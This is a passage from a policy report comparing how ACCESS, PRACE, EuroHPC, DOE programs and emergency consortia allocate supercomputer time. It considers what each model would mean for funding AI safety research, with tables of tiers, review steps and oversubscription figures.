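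High use doesn't prove value either, because the records show the hours charged to a project, and a badly planned simulation uses up hours as fast as a good one. Averages can also mislead. The social, behavioral and economic sciences appeared to use 248 percent of their allocated time, largely because one project overran its allocation by more than 2,000 percent.

The records show that the mix of subjects changed a great deal between 2011 and 2017 without any official target. Molecular biosciences grew from about 20 percent of all use to about 30 percent, while physics fell from about 20 percent to about 10 percent. The number of users nearly doubled over the same period.

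Strict review of small requests would probably have saved little computer time. Startup, Champion and educational allocations made up 70 percent of all allocations but only 8 percent of the computer time. ACCESS has since made small requests much easier.

### Why NSF replaced XSEDE's process

In January 2021, NSF invited bids to run a successor to XSEDE. *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem* (2021) offered up to $7.5 million over five years for the allocation work alone. Bidders had to explain how they would change XSEDE's process step by step, including through new ways of evaluating requests. NSF also wanted experiments with allocation methods for cloud services, machine learning and work that needs results in real time.

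One reason for the change was the variety of the machines. For decades, XSEDE and its predecessors could treat a core-hour as a rough common measure. By 2019, XSEDE was allocating time in node-hours, core-hours, GPU-hours and several other units, which its staff compared using improvised adjustments. The staff had started to calculate a dollar cost for each unit instead, by dividing what a machine cost to buy and run by the hours it would supply over its lifetime.

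NSF also wanted to reach more people. XSEDE was receiving over 400 research and startup requests a quarter, and a researcher with a modest project had to write a full proposal to get beyond a startup allocation. In *ACCESS* (2023), Boerner, Deems and colleagues, who helped to lead the new program, described a "marketplace" open to researchers at institutions of any size and in any discipline. ACCESS honored XSEDE's existing awards, then moved those projects into four new tiers.

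### The four tiers

The tiers differ in how much time they offer and how much evidence they demand, as ACCESS's *Project Types* sets out.

| | Explore | Discover | Accelerate | Maximize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in credits | 400,000 | 1.5 million | 3 million | None; awards are in each machine's own units |
| Proposal | Short overview | One page | Up to three pages | Up to ten pages, plus supporting documents |
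| Review | Eligibility and suitability | Eligibility and suitability | Merit review by panel members | Merit review by the full panel |
| When to apply | Any time | Any time | Any time | Every six months |

Explore suits a researcher who wants to try a machine, adapt some code or teach a small class. The applicant sends a summary of the planned work and a CV. For Discover, the applicant also describes the project's objectives and the kind of machine, storage and software it is expected to need. This description doesn't have to be exact, because ACCESS staff can advise on which machine to use.

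Accelerate applicants have to be more precise. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* asks them to estimate how many core-hours, node-hours or GPU-hours they need and to break the total down by computation. They also explain their methods and show that the team is ready. Reviewers can approve the request or recommend a Discover award instead.

ACCESS normally decides on requests in these three tiers within two weeks. It initially releases at most half the credit limit, so an Explore project starts with no more than 200,000 credits. To get the rest, a team must submit a progress report of up to three pages. Argonne takes hours back from slow projects, whereas ACCESS limits what an inactive project can tie up by withholding credits from the start. XDMoD's figures on unused allocations predate the ACCESS rule, so they can't show how well it works.

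A team with a research grant can keep its credits for as long as the grant lasts. A team without one gets 12 months and can extend the project to five years if it stays within its credit limit. A researcher can have a separate project for each grant, but the credits for any one grant cannot exceed the Accelerate limit of 3 million.

Teams that need more must apply for Maximize, where ACCESS kept most of XSEDE's process. The proposal must justify every run, and a separate document of up to five pages must show how the code performs. For the most competitive machines, teams must run those tests on the machine itself, with the model and job sizes they plan to use. ACCESS also kept XSEDE's two grounds for outright rejection. According to ACCESS, most cuts and rejections happen because teams have not justified the amount they request.

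The panel still reviews these proposals without considering how much computer time is available. If it recommends much more time than the machines can provide, ACCESS applies a formula that, like XSEDE's, favors small awards and NSF grantees.

Teams now wait longer for large allocations, though small ones have become faster to get. XSEDE held four rounds a year, but ACCESS moved Maximize to two in 2026. Applications for the second round closed on July 31, the panel met on August 31, and awards began on October 1. The next round opens on December 15, 2026, for awards starting on April 1, 2027. A team that missed the July deadline by a day had to wait eight months for a large allocation, although it could start on a smaller one in the meantime.

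### Exchanging credits for machine time

The center that operates a machine sets the rate at which project leaders exchange credits for time on it. A hypothetical example with round numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a center charges 50 credits for an hour on an A100 chip and 100 for an hour on an H100, the same ratio as at Illinois Computes. A Discover project that has received its first 750,000 credits could spend them as follows:

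- 500,000 credits ÷ 100 credits per hour = 5,000 GPU-hours on the H100
- 250,000 credits ÷ 50 credits per hour = 5,000 GPU-hours on the A100

If the team's code runs three times as fast on the H100 as on the A100, it should use all its credits there, because it gets three times the work for twice the credits. If the code runs only one and a half times as fast, the A100 does more work per credit. The team can exchange a few credits first, run a test and then decide where to use the rest. It can also ask to move unused time from one machine to another.

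The system resembles the "green stamps" of the 1995 debate, since researchers can use their credits at whichever center suits them. But ACCESS issues the credits itself, separately from research grants, and nobody can exchange them for cash or transfer them between projects.

The exchange rates aren't market prices either. A center can refuse or reduce an exchange because its machine is full or unsuited to the work. In the three smaller tiers, a shortage therefore appears only when a team tries to spend its credits, and the center decides how to respond. XSEDE's formula was crude, but it applied the same rule to every project. Boerner and colleagues planned a trial of more market-like rates, which centers could change with demand, lower during temporary "sales" or reduce when electricity was cheap.

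### Who can apply

ACCESS is open to researchers in every field, including the humanities. Graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects with their adviser's support, whereas XSEDE usually required project leaders to be faculty members, postdoctoral researchers or other full-time researchers. Company employees can also apply, as long as they intend to publish the results.

The rules became stricter after NSF issued new guidance on research security in July 2025. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025), dated September 24, requires project leaders to belong to a US institution. Leaders and users need an email address that matches their institution, so a Gmail account no longer qualifies. ACCESS also bars users connected with organizations on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's export-control list, and has been closing their accounts.

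ACCESS stopped processing requests from researchers without an institution, including requests to exchange credits for computing time. It did not cancel their existing allocations, but they can no longer exchange their unused credits. The change particularly affects retired and self-employed researchers, who cannot lead or join projects. Independent AI safety researchers are also excluded, but those employed by a US nonprofit research organization can still apply.

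## How did PRACE share Europe's largest supercomputers?

PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, shared supercomputers that belonged to several governments, whereas one government paid for most of the machines that XSEDE and ACCESS shared. Each country's taxpayers might reasonably have wanted the time for their own scientists, but from 2010 PRACE held a single competition for all the machines and awarded time on scientific quality, regardless of where applicants worked. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a European Union body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, has since taken over. It still uses lengthy peer review for large simulations, but its procedures for AI are faster and less selective.

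### The bargain between countries

PRACE began as a nonprofit association in Brussels in April 2010, with 21 members. France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to act as hosts and contribute time on their largest machines. PRACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* values the computing they provided over the first five years at up to €400 million. Switzerland became the fifth host in 2016. Each host paid for and ran its own supercomputers. All members paid an annual fee, and many also lent smaller national machines.

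At first, PRACE's pool had only one computer, Germany's JUGENE, then the fastest in Europe for public research. EUbusiness' *Scientists gain access to top European supercomputer* (2010) reported that scientists in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and the UK led the first ten winning projects. Germany therefore gave time to teams from three countries that never hosted a PRACE machine.

The official purpose, according to a 2018 PRACE fact sheet, was to make Europe more competitive by supporting high-impact research in every discipline. The hosts probably had practical motives too. Their scientists gained access to machines of several designs, and could apply for time elsewhere when the computer at home was old or unsuitable. A single review also saved work. PRACE's *Guide for Applicants to Tier-0 Resources* (2012) lists "no parallel assessment" among its principles, which meant that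 all the partner countries recognized one central review. ("Tier-0" was PRACE's term for the largest machines.) The countries probably also found it easier to agree on scientific quality as the basis for sharing time than on a quota for each country.

According to PRACE's *Impact of HPC Statistics & KPIs* (2023), 62 percent of the supercomputer time went to projects whose leader worked in a different country from the machine. PRACE was wrong to treat this as proof that nationality did not affect an applicant's chances, because a fair test would compare success rates by country among proposals of similar quality. The other 38 percent, which went to projects led from the machine's own country, is also higher than chance would suggest. If five hosts had supplied equal amounts of time and PRACE had matched projects to machines at random, that share would have been no more than 20 percent. But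 the hosts did not supply equal amounts, and applicants may have asked for the machines they knew best.

### Preparatory, project and multi-year access

PRACE offered short allocations for preparing code and long ones for research. Preparatory access gave a team two months to measure its code's performance or six months to improve it, with help from PRACE's experts if needed. Teams could not use this time for production runs, the computations that produce a project's scientific results. PRACE checked only whether these requests were technically sound. If there was not enough computing time for all of them, it granted suitable requests in order of arrival, according to *Overview of the PRACE Peer Review Process* by Tavares, Pineda and Kennedy.

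Project access provided a year of computing for the research itself, and PRACE normally held two competitions a year. Multi-year access covered two or three years, but PRACE committed hours only for the first year and treated the rest as tentative. Single-year and multi-year proposals competed on the same list. PRACE also reserved 0.5 percent of all computing time for Centres of Excellence, groups the European Commission selected that improve scientific software.

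*PRACE Project Access* (Giuffreda and Marsella, 2019) sets out the conditions for applicants. A project leader needed an employment contract as a researcher, the work had to be civilian, and PRACE rejected any proposal that another computing program had already accepted. The computing was free, but teams had to publish their results.

### How a proposal moved through review

PRACE's staff first spent about a week on an administrative check. They could reject a proposal because it was too long, used the wrong template or lacked a CV.

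Computing experts at the host sites then spent about two weeks on the technical assessment. They considered whether the project needed such a large machine, whether its software ran efficiently there, and whether a different machine would suit it better. They rated each proposal as strongly recommended, recommended or proposed for rejection. PRACE did not send proposals rejected at this stage to scientific reviewers.

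The scientific review took about two months. The Access Committee, a group of senior scientists, assigned two of its members to each proposal as rapporteurs. They found three outside experts, who scored the proposal from one to six. The two rapporteurs then agreed on a common grade. Applicants could suggest reviewers, but PRACE would use at most one.

Applicants had a right to reply before the committee decided. PRACE sent them the reviewers' concerns without the reviewers' names, and they could correct factual errors or supply missing information. The committee read the reply alongside the reviews. A team whose method was unfamiliar to a reviewer could therefore explain it in the same round instead of trying again six months later.

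The full committee then discussed each proposal. One rapporteur presented its strengths and weaknesses, technical members commented on its feasibility, and the other rapporteur could argue for a different grade. Members voted if they could not agree on a score. When two proposals were similar, the committee discussed them again and sometimes revised their grades. Finally, it ranked the proposals from all disciplines in one list. In 2012, smaller panels had first ranked the proposals in each field, and the committee then merged their lists.

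PRACE had scientists compare proposals across fields, whereas at INCITE managers of the computing centers make the final selection. PRACE told its reviewers that scientific excellence was "the single decisive criterion," but they also considered novelty, methods, management and publication plans, as well as relevance to the call if PRACE had stated a specific scope. PRACE could therefore have held a competition on one subject using the same reviewers and ranking, though it mostly kept its calls open to all fields, apart from a fast track for COVID-19 research.

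A separate allocation session matched the ranked projects to machines. PRACE normally worked down the list until it ran out of computer time or good enough proposals. But each project needed a particular kind of computer, so a project could presumably miss out on a popular machine while a lower-ranked one won time on another. The panel also considered what Giuffreda and Marsella call "administrative constraints and agreements of PRACE partners," which may have left the hosts some influence. PRACE's board confirmed the awards, and rejected applicants could appeal to the board on procedural grounds.

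The process was slow. Applications for the 24th call closed on November 4, 2021, and the winners could start on April 1, 2022, almost five months later.

### How hard it was to win

For its first call, PRACE received 68 applications requesting 1,870 million core-hours and awarded just over 320 million. If that was all the time available, the oversubscription ratio was:

1,870 million ÷ 320 million = 5.8

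PRACE published the hours it awarded in the 24th call but not the hours requested, so the first and 24th calls can be compared directly only by the number of projects. The first call drew 6.8 applications per award (68 ÷ 10), and the 24th drew 2.0 (62 ÷ 31). PRACE's average oversubscription in core-hours was also two. At that ratio, applicants in the 24th call would have requested about 4.3 billion core-hours. The table adds results for the 22nd call from PRACE and for the 23rd from PRACE (2021). The first row counts all applications, and the others count only eligible ones.

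| Call | Proposals | Awards | Proposals per award | Core-hours awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (2010) | 68 | 10 | 6.8 | over 320 million | 32 million |
| 22nd (2020) | 61 | 43 | 1.4 | 1,920 million | 45 million |
| 23rd (2021) | 61 | 43 | 1.4 | 1,997 million | 46 million |
| 24th (2021) | 62 | 31 | 2.0 | 2,136 million | 69 million |

Competition eased mainly because the hosts supplied more computing time. The number of proposals was almost the same in 2021 as in 2010, partly because PRACE had raised its minimum allocation and its quality threshold.

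The supply of computer time depended on whether the hosts would renew their contributions. Their first five-year commitment was running out by the tenth call, and oversubscription reached a factor of five before the second phase began with the 14th call. Some hosts contributed extra hours in the meantime. In the second phase, PRACE offered about 2 billion core-hours per call, and 2.5 billion from the 19th call.

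At first, PRACE could not award all of the additional time, even though every call was oversubscribed. Much of the time was on newer kinds of machine, and some researchers' code was not ready to run on them.

More than half of PRACE's 2021 proposals came from project leaders who had never applied before. But mathematics and computer science won only three of the 74 awards in the 22nd and 24th calls combined, while chemistry and materials science won 31. PRACE's announcements don't give the number of applications in each field, so the difference may reflect who applied rather than how the committee judged the proposals.

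### A tenth of the time for industry

PRACE opened its competitions to companies in 2012, and at first companies competed directly with academics. From the 19th call in 2019, PRACE gave proposals led by industry researchers priority for 10 percent of the total time. These projects could last only one year.

PRACE reported that non-academic use rose over the next three calls and credited the new track. Its figures do not separate the track's effect from other changes in companies' interest, but the timing is consistent with PRACE's explanation.

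The industry track was still small. It produced four awards in the 22nd call, including one to Renault for research on hydrogen engines, and two in the 24th. Ten percent of the time awarded in the 24th call would have been about 214 million core-hours. Safran Helicopter Engines, one of the two industrial winners, received 35.6 million to study sustainable aviation fuels. The other would have needed 178 million to use up the rest, but the largest award PRACE highlighted in that call was 118 million. Companies therefore probably did not use the full 10 percent reserved for them. Reserving time for a group makes it easier for its members to win, but it doesn't ensure that enough of them will apply.

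### DECI and national return

PRACE also ran the Distributed European Computing Initiative (DECI), for projects that needed a kind of machine unavailable in their own country, but not one of Europe's largest. Countries contributed time on medium-sized machines, and experts reviewed the proposals for scientific merit. *PRACE Access*, from Ireland's national computing center (ICHEC), describes the allocation principle as *juste retour*, or fair return. Projects from each contributing country received at least 70 percent of the computing time it had contributed. Up to 30 percent was for projects from countries that contributed nothing.

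A hypothetical example shows a possible drawback of this guarantee. Suppose countries A and B each contribute 10 million core-hours and country C contributes none. Reviewers rank all the proposals together, and proposals from A account for 4 million of the top-ranked 20 million core-hours, those from B for 11 million and those from C for 5 million.

| Country | Contribution | Award by rank alone | Guarantee or limit under DECI |
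|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 4 million | At least 7 million |
| B | 10 million | 11 million | At least 7 million |
| C | 0 | 5 million | At most 6 million |

Under DECI, A must receive another 3 million core-hours, which go to proposals that reviewers ranked below the cutoff. Better proposals from B or C lose the same amount. In return, A's government knows it will get most of its contribution back, and A's scientists can exchange time on their own machine for time on one that suits them better.

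Under PRACE's main competition, country A would have contributed 10 million core-hours and received 4 million. Its government might accept that for years if it believed in the common purpose or expected its scientists to do better next time, but it could also leave when its commitment expired. DECI gave up some scientific quality to make contributing less risky for each country. Countries that pooled computing for AI safety would face the same choice between quality and risk, particularly if most of the strong applicants worked in one or two of them.

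### How EuroHPC divided the machines

By the late 2010s, the European Commission was worried about the size of the machines as well as who used them. In making the case for EuroHPC, it put the annual shortfall in supercomputing spending at €500–750 million. The EU set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy machines jointly with national governments.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) divides each machine's time according to who paid for it. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and up to 35 percent for medium-sized ones, and receives the same share of the time. The host country, or the group of countries that paid the rest, gets the remaining time, which is always at least half, and can set its own rules for using it. EuroHPC JU normally distributes the EU's share through open calls and peer review, so scientists elsewhere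 in Europe can compete for it.

PRACE ran the peer review for the first EuroHPC machines. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking took over the review at the end of 2022, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Computing is free for public users and for innovation by small companies. Larger companies pay market prices for commercial work, which may take up no more than 20 percent of the EU's time on any machine.

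### Access today and the AI Factories

The EU has since made AI a large part of this system. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data facilities, training and expert support. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) counted 19 selected factories in March, with the largest expected to have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30 percent of the EU's time for industrial AI and up to 25 percent for AI in science. If the EU paid for half of a machine, those limits would equal 15 and 12.5 percent of its total time.

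EuroHPC JU now offers eight main types of access. The last three in the table are for industry.

| Type | Use | Deadlines | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Performance tests | Monthly | 2 weeks |
| Development | Writing and improving code | Monthly | 2 weeks |
| Regular | Large projects | Twice a year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest projects | Twice a year | 6 months |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Research that relies on AI | About every two months | 1 month |
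| Playground | First trials by new users | None | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | None | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | Twice a month | Expert panel |

Playground is fast because EuroHPC JU skips scientific review. It checks only eligibility and technical suitability, and serves applicants in order of arrival. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits projects to three months, so 50,000 GPU-hours would keep about 23 GPUs running continuously. That equals only 6,250 node-hours on Frontier, where the scheduler counts eight GPUs per node, and is far less than INCITE looks for in a project.

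Most academic AI safety researchers could not use these quick routes, because EuroHPC JU restricts them to industry. A safety startup could apply, but a university group would normally need AI for Science, whose next deadline is December 11, 2026. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), winners get six months of access, starting within a month of the deadline. Experts assess excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. EuroHPC JU then makes awards in order of arrival, whereas PRACE ranked proposals against each other. Awarding in order of arrival is faster, but a very good proposal can lose to an adequate one that arrived earlier.

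### Do the rules favor trustworthy or safe AI?

The AI for Science call lists "a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence" alongside machine learning, foundation models and generative AI, but it does not make safety research a priority or reserve time for it. Neither do EuroHPC JU's descriptions of its three industrial calls. A separate 2026 grant call, now closed, mentioned trustworthy AI, but it funded cooperation among the AI factories, according to Ideal-ist's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas*.

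The law uses stronger language. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) limits eligibility for EuroHPC machines built or upgraded for AI to proposals for developing "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. Every applicant must meet this condition, including a company building a medical chatbot, so it gives safety researchers no advantage.

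The rule could even cause difficulty for safety researchers, who sometimes train a model to behave badly on purpose to test whether anyone can detect or correct the behavior. An official who read the rule literally might ask how such a model counts as trustworthy. The same regulation also lists testing, evaluation and validation among the main uses of these machines, which would help the researchers make their case.

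The EU used another competition to direct computing toward a specific AI goal. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February that one project would receive up to 2.5 percent of all EuroHPC capacity for a year to train a frontier model. The model had to be equivalent in scale to at least 400 billion parameters and was meant to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. In June, the European Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

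EuroHPC JU can also grant time without a call to projects that the EU considers strategic. Destination Earth, a program to build a digital model of the planet, is due to receive time this way in 2027 and 2028. Other examples in the 2021 regulation include brain research, genomics and shared health data, but not AI safety. The list is only illustrative, so the EU could presumably add safety research without changing the law.

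## How has supercomputer time been steered toward government missions?

The open competitions in the United States and Europe mostly let scientists choose the subject, but governments have also given out supercomputer time for their own purposes. The DOE runs a yearly competition that favors its missions. In 2020 it helped create an emergency pool of computers for COVID-19 research, and PRACE opened a fast track for the same purpose in Europe. In late 2025 the DOE began the Genesis Mission, which offers researchers money, AI models and computing together.

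Programs like these can fail if their purpose is too vague for reviewers to tell which proposals serve it. They can also select relevant proposals but change little, because the same researchers would have done the work anyway.

### A yearly competition for the DOE's missions

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is named after Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the DOE office responsible for the machines. It emphasizes risky but potentially very beneficial projects that relate directly to the DOE's mission, respond to a national emergency, or bring new researchers to the largest computers.

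According to the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals*, ALCC has about 20 million node-hours to award on Frontier for the year from July 2026 to June 2027. It has another 16 million on Aurora, 1 million on Polaris and 3.5 million on NERSC's Perlmutter. If Frontier has roughly 63 million allocatable node-hours a year, as INCITE's awards suggest, ALCC's share of Frontier is about the 30 percent maximum.

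Awards depend on the quality of the research, its computational merit, and how well it responds to Department of Energy (DOE) and national priorities. The DOE's *Proposal Submission Information* asks applicants to name an "area of alignment" and give a contact for the program manager or sponsor supporting the work. Outside scientists and computing experts review the proposals, much as they do for INCITE. DOE program managers also review them.

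A working group of program managers and ASCR's leaders then makes the final choice, using both the reviews and the department's priorities. At INCITE, the computing centers' managers choose projects mainly for their potential impact. ALCC is not much faster than INCITE. Applications for 2026–27 closed on January 26, the department promised decisions by May 29, and projects could start on July 1.

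Program managers should have little trouble recognizing a relevant proposal, since they help decide what counts as relevant. But the mission of the Department of Energy (DOE) excludes very little. The department's list of mission applications includes nuclear, fossil and renewable energy, biology, computer science and cosmology. *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025) records that in 2025 a group led by Thomas Blum of the University of Connecticut won 2 million node-hours on Frontier and another 2 million on Aurora to study the muon, a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier. The work has no obvious bearing on the energy supply, but it falls within the mission because the DOE has long supported particle physics.

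A mission this broad lets officials change the emphasis without changing the rules. When the Department of Energy (DOE) awarded 18 million node-hours to 45 projects in 2022, its announcement listed climate change first among the national challenges they addressed (insideHPC, *DOE Awards 18M HPC Node Hours to 45 ASCR Projects*, 2022). When it awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in July 2025, its announcement gave examples from energy, medicine and fluid dynamics, many of them involving AI, and did not mention climate (Department of Energy, 2025). Press releases are a poor guide to which projects won, so the awards may have changed less than the publicity. Still, a safety program that relied on "national priorities" could lose its purpose when the government changed. No list of winners for 2026–27 was easy to find in early December 2026.

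ALCC provides computer time but no research money, so in principle it could show what computing achieves by itself. However, the DOE's announcements list the winners and their planned work without comparing them with the applicants who lost. Applicants also have to describe their financial support, so many winners were probably already working on their subjects. ALCC may help such teams finish sooner or attempt a larger calculation, but it is less likely to be the reason they chose the subject.

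### The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium

In early March 2020, US agencies and technology companies were each offering computers for research on COVID-19, with little coordination. DCD traces the COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium to a phone call from Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, to the White House science office. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is an insiders' account of what followed, as all eight authors sat on the consortium's executive committee.

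| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 17 | Gil takes the idea to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer |
| March 19 | The organizers ask XSEDE to handle proposals |
| March 22 | XSEDE's application system is ready, and the White House announces the consortium |
| March 24 | A research team submits the first proposal |
| March 26 | The first project starts |
| May 9 | The number of proposals reaches 100 |

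The founding members included IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, NASA, the DOE and the NSF. They signed no contracts with one another, but each agreed to a short statement that it would provide computing and expertise free of charge and at its own risk, and would not try to influence the others.

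By November 2020 the consortium had 43 members, many of them outside the United States. Their machines had a combined capacity of 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations per second, up from 330 petaflops in March, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). This figure counts the machines' full capacity, although most of them also had other users. The organizers had no time to connect the members' computers to a common accounting system, so they never collected data on how much computing the COVID-19 projects used.

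A panel of scientists from many organizations reviewed each proposal on five criteria:

- its potential benefits for the response to COVID-19
- whether the technical approach was feasible
- whether it needed high-performance computing
- the team's experience with such computing
- the resources it would require

A second panel, drawn from the organizations lending computers, then matched each recommended project to a machine. Researchers could ask for one they already knew. Finally, the team signed the host's usual user agreement. This typically took only a day or two, though the organizers had expected it to be slow.

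This speed depended on an existing system. XSEDE was handling nearly 2,000 requests a year and could adapt its software and procedures in days. The National Science Foundation's 2022 presentation *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* lists "Don't reinvent process" among its lessons. It recommends a permanent capability for submitting and reviewing proposals, as well as data and sharing agreements prepared before the next emergency.

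The COVID-19 HPC Consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. Reviewers could tell more easily whether a proposal concerned COVID-19 than whether the work would help anybody during the pandemic. In its later phase, the consortium narrowed its focus to subjects such as virus mutations, combinations of existing drugs and patients' responses to infection, and looked for projects that could have an effect within six months. It stopped accepting requests on May 1, 2022, according to the consortium's *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*.

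By the end of 2021 the projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products. Jeremy Smith's group at the University of Tennessee used the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud to predict which compounds might act against the virus. Laboratory tests identified three approved drugs that made live virus less infectious, and two of the group's compounds had entered clinical trials by the time Brase and colleagues wrote. Amanda Randles's group at Duke University simulated airflow through a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs. Its time on Microsoft's cloud enabled the group to apply for emergency authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration.

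These results are promising, but a compound in a trial is not yet a treatment. Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term impact on the pandemic "mixed." The projects closest to patients, which should have helped soonest, were less successful than the basic research. Brase and colleagues suggest that these teams had less experience with supercomputers, faced restrictions on patient data and had too few links with hospitals and emergency services. They conclude that the consortium should have worked with health agencies earlier.

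The consortium also accepted only work that its users could publish. Without formal agreements, it had no way to protect a company's secrets, which probably reduced its value to drug developers.

### PRACE's fast track

In Europe, a small scientific committee began work on March 21, 2020, and PRACE published its call three days later. In *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe*, López, Del Debbio and colleagues (2021) compare this fast track with PRACE's regular competitions. Many of them worked for PRACE or the centers that supplied the time.

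| | Regular call | COVID-19 fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 57 in the 19th call and 59 in the 20th | 80 in four months |
| Review | 5 months | A few days |
| Smallest project | 35 million core-hours | Decided case by case |
| Usual length of project | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total awarded | 2.5 billion core-hours | 0.5 billion core-hours |

The fast track awarded a fifth as much computing time as a regular call, but its projects ran for half as long. While running, they therefore used computing time at about 40 percent of the rate of a regular call's projects.

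PRACE promised to evaluate each application to its COVID-19 fast-track call within one week (KTH, *PRACE Fast Track Call re COVID-19*). It suggested projects of three to six months that used 30 to 50 million core-hours, but would consider other sizes (PRACE, 2020). Applicants had to make a convincing case that their research would help with the crisis and commit to sharing the results. The committee used at most three reviewers per proposal, and none for some.

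López and colleagues classed only two of the 80 proposals as outside the call's scope. Reviewers found it harder to choose among relevant proposals that resembled one another. Seventeen teams wanted to screen large collections of molecules for possible drugs, often with similar methods and the same compounds. Such screening produces many false leads because molecules tend to stick to one another in simulations whether or not they would work as medicines. The committee therefore required a plan for laboratory tests and gave time to only six of these projects.

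The committee had decided not to support overlapping work, so that the limited time would cover more approaches. It recognized that this could favor the first team to apply on a topic over a better-prepared team that applied later. It also had to filter out what López and colleagues call "opportunistic science," proposals that used the pandemic to get easy access to large computers, and it redirected some of these to the regular competition. An AI safety program with generous computing resources could expect similar proposals, which would be harder to spot because relevance to AI safety is less obvious than relevance to a specific virus.

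By December 2020 PRACE had reviewed 83 proposals from 21 countries and awarded time to 30, or 36 percent, according to HPCwire's *PRACE Boosts Support to COVID-19 Research* (2020). Once it became clear that COVID-19 damaged particular organs, the committee supported three projects simulating the heart and lungs. It had not planned for this work, so a fixed list of priorities would have excluded these projects.

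The committee also relaxed its technical standards. Many epidemiologists' programs were not ready for supercomputers, so PRACE placed some less prepared projects on national machines instead of rejecting them. It still received no proposals that combined infection models with data on people's movements and the economy, although governments could have used such models to plan lockdowns.

López and colleagues wrote that the effect on the pandemic was "still difficult to measure." They argued that a few months of simulation can speed up research but shouldn't be expected to produce a cure, because a simulation is often only the first step toward a new drug. On this view, the researchers, data and software for an emergency pool need to be ready before the emergency.

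### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the DOE in charge of it. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American investment in science and engineering within a decade, chiefly by using AI. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that in December the DOE announced over $320 million in investments to start building the necessary tools, including a shared computing platform. The mission is linked to the COVID-19 consortium through Gil, now the DOE's under secretary for science, and Kratsios, who heads the White House science office.

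The Department of Energy published 26 national challenges in February 2026 and invited proposals on March 17. Applications were due April 28 for Phase I and May 19 for teams applying directly for Phase II (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). Phase I winners can apply for Phase II by December 17, 2026, so the department can see some early work before it commits more money.

The Department of Energy announced 278 projects on July 22 in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. The department described the selection as a rigorous merit review, but its announcement did not explain how reviewers weighed scientific quality against the mission. The announcement also did not give the number of applications, though it called the response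 the largest to any funding opportunity in the department's history.

Skinner (2026) reported that the 278 awards would share up to $5 billion, whereas MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) put the available research funding at about $293 million. The larger figure probably refers to the whole initiative, since Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) gives it as the total of federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission. In October the DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 by the count in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

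Besides money, the teams get access to the Genesis Mission Platform, which offers software for building AI agents, advanced models from industry partners, and supercomputers at the national laboratories and partner facilities. After several delays, the department demonstrated the platform on the day it announced the projects, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Microsoft promised another $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years. Divided equally among the first 278 teams, that would be about $48,000 a year each.

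In its announcements, the DOE does not say how many node-hours each Genesis team will receive, or whether a team must compete again for a large allocation. The leader of an INCITE project, by contrast, knows the size of the allocation from the start. Without similar figures for Genesis, outsiders can't tell how much supercomputer time the mission is redirecting.

The open competitions' official shares of supercomputer time have not changed so far. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* keeps the program's usual limit of 60 percent in the 2027 call, the program's first since Genesis began, and ALCC has kept its usual range.

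If those programs use their full shares, Genesis teams can get time on Frontier or Aurora only from the directors' discretionary share or by winning it through INCITE or ALCC, though they could also use other machines. Genesis could therefore affect open science without changing the official shares. Its teams could use up the discretionary time that newcomers need for test runs, and applicants may add AI to their INCITE proposals to match their new grants.

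The mission tells reviewers to look for a specific method, the use of AI, but covers a very wide range of subjects. Its challenges include the causes of chronic disease, the power grid, early detection of biological threats and faster design of weapons. The October awards cover fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes, microchips and particle physics. Reviewers can easily check whether a proposal uses AI, but any team with a simulation can add a machine-learning step to it. It is much harder to judge whether using AI would make science more productive. The COVID-19 programs had the opposite problem, because they specified the subject but not the method.

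### Did computing time move these fields?

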